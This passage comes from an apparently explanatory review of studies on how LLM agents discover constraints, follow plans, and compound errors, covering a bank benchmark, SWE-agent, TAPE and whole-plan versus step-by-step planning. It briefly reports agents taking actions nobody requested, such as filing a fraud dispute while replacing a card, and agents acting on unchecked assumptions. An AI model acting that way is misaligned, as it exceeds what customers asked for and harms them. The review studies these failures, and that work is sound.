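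Most models usually found a plan that broke no constraint, but many of these models' plans weren't good enough to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest case, with 91.2% in the first column and 34.5% in the second. The judges gave the lowest marks for effectiveness (whether the plan would achieve the goal) and the next lowest for physical plausibility. As with CARL's thin travel plans, an agent can satisfy constraints by planning something less useful.

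Forgetting explains only part of this. When Liu and colleagues listed every known constraint in the prompt at each turn, the share of plans without violations typically rose by 5 to 15 points, but the pass rate rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. The result resembles the bank's control, in which agents given all the relevant rules still failed most tasks.

In a further test, agents received comments on the qualities the judges had marked down and could revise their plans up to six times. Pass rates rose by about 10 points, but the share of plans that broke no constraint fell by roughly 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models focus on the latest comment and overlook earlier constraints.

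User constraints were harder than world constraints when tested separately. A missing iron rules out one tool, but if the user dislikes heat, the agent has to work out which tools are hot and rule out all of them. Scores also fell as the number of constraints grew. Plans got worse as conversations went on, but this evidence is weaker because the easier tasks end early and only the harder ones remain in later turns.

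The models that uncovered the most constraints per turn also passed most often, with correlations of about 0.9 across the ten models. Liu and colleagues think these models may try more varied plans after a rejection. That is a good strategy here because the agent only describes what it would do, so a bad plan does no harm. It would be a terrible strategy for an agent that carried out its plans, which might close an account before learning that the closure prevents it from opening a new one.

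### What to look up, and when to act

In the bank example, the agent can put off the risky calls until it knows more. It can verify Chen and look up the accounts without ruling out any option. Closing an account might block a later request, so the agent should read the rules for all four requests before the first closure. It can then act without a complete plan, as long as it knows the next call won't block something the customer still wants.

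Reading the rules once at the start isn't enough, though. In the credit card task, the fee waiver becomes relevant only after the customer gives her reason for leaving. Sierra found that the weakest agents search once and rely on what they find, while the strongest search again when the conversation changes. If a customer mentions a medical emergency halfway through, a new search may turn up a procedure that didn't apply before.

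Better agents also search more precisely. GPT-5.5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-5.2 while averaging 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. Sierra's third observation is that many agents don't stop after carrying out the right actions, but add one that nobody requested, such as filing a fraud dispute while replacing a card. These patterns come from comparing different models, so they don't prove that making a weak agent search again would improve it.

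Shi and colleagues found that the most common cause of failure, at about 23% of failures, was searching inefficiently or acting on an assumption. In one task, the customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. Many agents assumed she meant credit cards and recommended several, although the bank pays referral bonuses on other accounts too. Another 4% of failures came from believing the customer without checking, such as when a customer says that the bank has approved all her disputes and asks for the money.

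In one experiment, Shi and colleagues also let agents write files, which they could have used to list the rules they had found. GPT-5.2 never wrote anything, even when told to. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro occasionally saved a summary but never referred to it again. Allowing agents to write files made no significant difference to their scores.

Looking things up also takes time. With the command line, GPT-5.2 ran about 49 commands per task and took 26 minutes, while Opus ran 21 and took three minutes for nearly the same score. Part of that gap comes from the speed of each provider's servers, but a customer would have waited about three minutes for a typical reply from GPT-5.2.

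## Whether agents carry out the plan they made

An agent that has found the rules and made a plan that follows them can still fail by not following the plan. In most systems the plan is only text in the prompt. The agent chooses each action based on everything it has read so far, and after dozens of calls the plan is a small part of that text.

### Following an instructed plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. Its standard prompt contains a plan with four phases:

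1. Navigate: read the relevant files and find the bug.
2. Reproduce: write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validate: run the tests again and write new ones.

A program sorted each action into one of these phases or marked it as outside the plan. It then scored the run in three ways:

- coverage = phases of the plan that appear in the run / phases in the plan
- order = phases that first appear in the right sequence / phases in the plan
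- fidelity = phases in the plan / phases in the plan plus any other kinds of phase in the run

Overall compliance is the cube root of the product of the three scores. Suppose an agent reads the code, patches it and submits. It covers two of the four phases, both in order, and does nothing extra, so its compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^⅓ = 0.63. An agent that covers all four phases but writes the test before reading the code still has three in sequence, so it scores 0.91. The scale is lenient, since the first agent scores 0.63 without testing anything.

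The table gives results for runs in which SWE-agent repeated the plan every five steps. Compliance was about the same without these reminders, except that DeepSeek-V3 complied less.

| Model | Phases covered, bug fixed | Phases covered, not fixed | Compliance, bug fixed | Compliance, not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 99% | 97% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
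| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 28% | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Three of the four models often skipped phases, usually the reproduction test. Out-of-order phases were rarer here. GPT-5 mini's order score equals its coverage score, so it completed the phases it carried out in sequence. DeepSeek-V3's scores imply that it carried out one phase out of order in roughly one run in six. Under the standard plan without reminders, both DeepSeek models often wrote the test before looking at the code.

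Compliance was clearly higher in successful runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. This doesn't prove that following the plan fixed the bugs, because a run that breaks down early completes fewer phases and also produces no working patch. GPT-5 mini's failed runs were slightly more compliant than its successful ones, probably because it skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

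### Changing the plan

Rerunning the same tasks with a changed plan gives better evidence. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini because they already work in much the same way without instructions. It was larger for the DeepSeek models, which followed the plan least, and especially for R1. Without the plan, the DeepSeek models mostly went straight from reading to patching.

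| Change to the standard plan | Effect on bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Remove the reproduction phase | Lower for all four models |
| Remove the validation phase | Much lower for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Run the project's existing tests at the start and end | Lower for models that don't normally do this |
| Summarise the changes at the end | Little effect, except a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
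| Patch before reproducing | Somewhat lower for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, no real change for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Repeat the plan every five steps | Higher for all four models |

A plan with a missing phase could be worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only that phase. The incomplete plan seems to have suppressed a useful habit. Similarly, if a company's written procedure omits a check, an agent could skip a check it would otherwise have made.

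The agents also ignored some bad instructions. When the plan put patching first, Devstral-small usually wrote the reproduction test first anyway. Reminders raised success rates for all four models but raised compliance with the plan only for DeepSeek-V3, so they probably helped mainly by bringing agents back from distractions such as exploring unrelated folders.

A good plan can also prevent an agent from fixing a bug. In a single comparison, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs only without the plan, or between 4 and 16 after allowing for chance. In these cases, the agent with the plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing its patch to pass the test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, although it may have remembered the solution from training.

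Chance strongly affects all these comparisons. When the researchers ran the standard plan three times, GPT-5 mini got the same result each time on only 401 of 497 tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 on 287. The main findings held on the tasks with stable results. R1's results are still hard to interpret because it wrote malformed tool calls on 349 tasks with one altered plan and 413 with another, which often ended the run. The drops in its results with those plans therefore reflect trouble with the tool format at least as much as planning.

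Compliance was 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that models are less likely to have seen in training. That comparison covers only 31 tasks. The researchers chose them because at least one model had solved them with the standard plan, so the selection favours that plan over the alternatives.

### A plan the agent wrote itself

SWE-agent's plan comes from its developers. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tests whether agents follow plans they wrote themselves, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. Each model wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary loop with the plan in its prompt. On household chores (ALFWorld), web tasks (Mind2Web) and software repair, the agents carried out every step in the declared order in only 12% to 45% of runs. On a second set of web tasks (WebArena), they did so in 42% to 68%.

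Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Much of this decline is expected because longer plans have more steps at which an agent can deviate. An agent that carries out each step 80% of the time would complete 41% of four-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. The percentages are rough because the program that matched actions to steps agreed only weakly with human annotators, though the annotators agreed no better with each other.

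Writing the plan hardly affected success. Compared with the same loop without a plan, scores were higher in six of twelve combinations of model and benchmark and lower in the other six, differing by at most 4.4 points. PolicyGuide's workflow graph also brought no clear gain in success when it appeared only in the agent's prompt.

The researchers then had a program control the steps. In the simplest version, the model writes a plan and the program takes it through that plan without revisions. This did better than putting the plan in the prompt in nine of the twelve combinations and worse in two. The largest gain was Gemma's on ALFWorld, from 15.3% to 51.5%, but Gemma had scored only 11.2% in the plain loop, so part of the gain may come from fixing a more basic difficulty with the loop. The largest loss was DeepSeek's on WebArena, from 47.2% to 37.2%. A fixed plan may work badly on websites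 because the agent writes it before seeing most of the pages. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) describes web agents that failed on easy tasks because they followed a detailed plan that specified exact words or sections to look for.

DeepSeek's best result on ALFWorld was 91.8%, achieved when the program carried out several candidate plans separately and a judge picked the best outcome. With the plan in the prompt, it scored 48.0%. Three attempts in an ordinary loop with the same judge did not close the gap, so the extra attempts don't account for all of it. However, this method works only if the agent can start each attempt afresh. If changing a shirt in a customer's order locks the order, for example, a shop can't then try another plan on it.

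### How small errors add up

*TAPE* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in tasks where one mistake can make the goal unreachable. In a *planning error*, the agent decides on an action after which it can no longer succeed. In a *sampling error*, the agent takes a different action from the one it decided on, because a language model generates its output partly at random.

An agent that plans to change the shirt before the address makes a planning error. If it reasons that the address must come first but then calls the tool for changing items, it makes a sampling error. Their own example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. The agent concluded that it should move right to push the last box onto its target, but it issued the action "up".

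Let *p* be the chance of a planning error at each step and *s* the chance of a slip. Let *b* be the chance that a slip ruins a good decision, and *r* the chance that a slip rescues a bad one. The chance that a step leaves the goal within reach is

q = (1 − p)(1 − s·b) + p·s·r

If the rates stay constant, a task of *T* steps succeeds with probability qᵀ, where q is the probability that a single step succeeds. Suppose the agent plans badly at 2% of steps and slips at 1%, and that either error makes the step fail. Then q = 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.970.

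| Steps | Both errors | Planning errors only | Two independent candidates per step, no slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 82% | 99.6% |
| 30 | 40% | 55% | 98.8% |
| 50 | 22% | 36% | 98.0% |

An agent that gets 97% of its steps right therefore fails most 30-step tasks. The last column shows the improvement Jeong and colleagues hope for. If the agent has two independent ideas at each step and something reliably picks a good one whenever there is one, planning fails only when both are bad, which happens at 0.04% of steps.

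### Binding the agent to a plan

TAPE tries to reduce both kinds of error:

1. A language model writes several complete plans, normally four, and predicts the state after each action.
2. It merges identical states, so that the plans form a graph. A path can now begin with one plan and finish with another.
3. It estimates what each action will cost and which states reach the goal or make it impossible.
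4. A solver finds the best path that stays within the budget of steps, time or money.
5. The program restricts the model's output so that it can produce only the next action on that path.
6. After each action, the program compares the real state with the predicted one. If they differ, the model writes new plans and the process starts again.

Jeong and colleagues tested TAPE on Sokoban, ALFWorld, multi-step factual questions and arithmetic problems, adding tight budgets to make mistakes hard to recover from. In the arithmetic problems, for example, the agent has to choose between fast tools that often fail and slow ones that use up its time. With GPT-4.1 mini, TAPE did better on all four benchmarks than a ReAct agent and an agent with a plan in its prompt. The improvement averaged 21 points on the harder versions.

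Sokoban can be studied more closely because a program can determine exactly which moves make the puzzle impossible to finish. In the easy version, the agent must finish a six-step puzzle within eight steps.

| Agent | Planning errors | Slips | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Plan in the prompt | 47.7% | 4.7% | 17% |
| TAPE | 36.7% | 0.0% | 46% |

Planning errors were far more common than slips for every agent. TAPE removed the slips but left more than a third of decisions wrong. If each step had two independent candidates and a perfect selector, ReAct's 50.7% error rate would have fallen to about 26%. The four plans come from the same model, so they probably share many mistakes, and the solver relies on that model's predictions of which states are dead ends.

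The formula also fits these results badly. At a constant error rate of 36.7%, TAPE would complete a six-step puzzle about 6% of the time, but it completed 46%. This is probably because errors cluster. Once a box is stuck, every later move counts as another planning error, so the rates are a poor measure of how often an agent makes its first mistake. The formula is more useful for showing that long tasks are risky than for predicting scores.

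Extra attempts at planning don't explain TAPE's advantage. When the other agents also sampled four plans at each step and used the best, ReAct succeeded in 8% of runs and the agent with a plan in its prompt in 22%. TAPE's success rate fell to 42% without the solver, 38% without replanning and 36% without the restriction on output. Each score comes from 100 runs on only ten maps, so any one of these three drops could be due to chance. Removing all three parts lowered the success rate to 11%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. TAPE also succeeded less often with eight plans than with four, perhaps because the model made more mistakes when merging them.

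The model knew the rules in all of these settings. The Sokoban prompt explains every kind of move, and the researchers changed ALFWorld to tell the agent where objects are and which actions depend on which. In the shirt order example, TAPE would help only if the model predicted the lock in at least one plan. Otherwise, the program might make the agent follow the wrong plan exactly, and the mismatch check would detect the order's new status only after the item change.

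### Whole plans and single steps

Planning everything at the start also costs less. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared it with planning one call at a time on about 3,000 questions. Most required querying a knowledge base, for example to find a film under an hour long with a particular actor. The rest, from the HotpotQA dataset, required searching Wikipedia. Both agents had the same tools, instructions and examples. The agent that planned everything at the start revised its plan only when a call failed, which in the knowledge-base tasks meant that the call returned no valid result.

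The table gives accuracy in percent, first with a whole plan and then step by step.

| Questions | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4 → 80.6 | 90.1 → 91.2 | 83.4 → 84.8 | 90.8 → 87.0 |
| GrailQA | 72.5 → 72.6 | 80.4 → 78.2 | 72.2 → 74.0 | 84.5 → 69.1 |
| WebQSP | 75.1 → 72.9 | 77.1 → 75.9 | 78.0 → 78.4 | 81.5 → 79.9 |
| GraphQ | 53.5 → 54.0 | 70.4 → 70.2 | 62.0 → 59.4 | 74.9 → 57.7 |
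| HotpotQA | 57.2 → 60.4 | 60.5 → 59.3 | 51.7 → 61.5 | 54.5 → 51.9 |

Neither planning everything at the start nor planning step by step was consistently more accurate. Whole plans did better in eleven comparisons and step-by-step planning in nine. Some of the differences are real, but they depend on the model. Gemini 3 Flash did much worse with step-by-step planning on two sets of questions, while Qwen3-235B scored nearly ten points higher with it on HotpotQA. Questions that needed longer chains of calls were harder with both approaches.

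The agents differed much more clearly in how much text they used. The step-by-step agent processed between 1.3 and 4.7 times as much input text, because each new call to the model includes the tool descriptions and the history again. It usually generated less text, except with GPT-5 mini, which produced new reasoning at every step and generated up to 2.2 times as much.

Repeated calls may explain Gemini's losses. When it worked step by step, it made the same call with the same arguments at least twice on 29% of GrailQA questions, compared with 2% when it wrote whole plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the rest of the plan after a failure prompts the model to try a different approach instead of repeating the call.

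These tasks are unusually well suited to making a whole plan before acting. The question is complete from the start and doesn't change, and the agent's calls only read data. If a search fails, the agent loses some time and can try again. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks like these and say that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploratory ones.

Customer service lacks most of these conditions. The customer may add a request after the agent has made its plan. Replanning only after a call fails is also dangerous when calls change records, since the shirt order locks without any call failing. An agent could still plan its lookups together to save tokens, and reconsider the plan before each call that changes a record.
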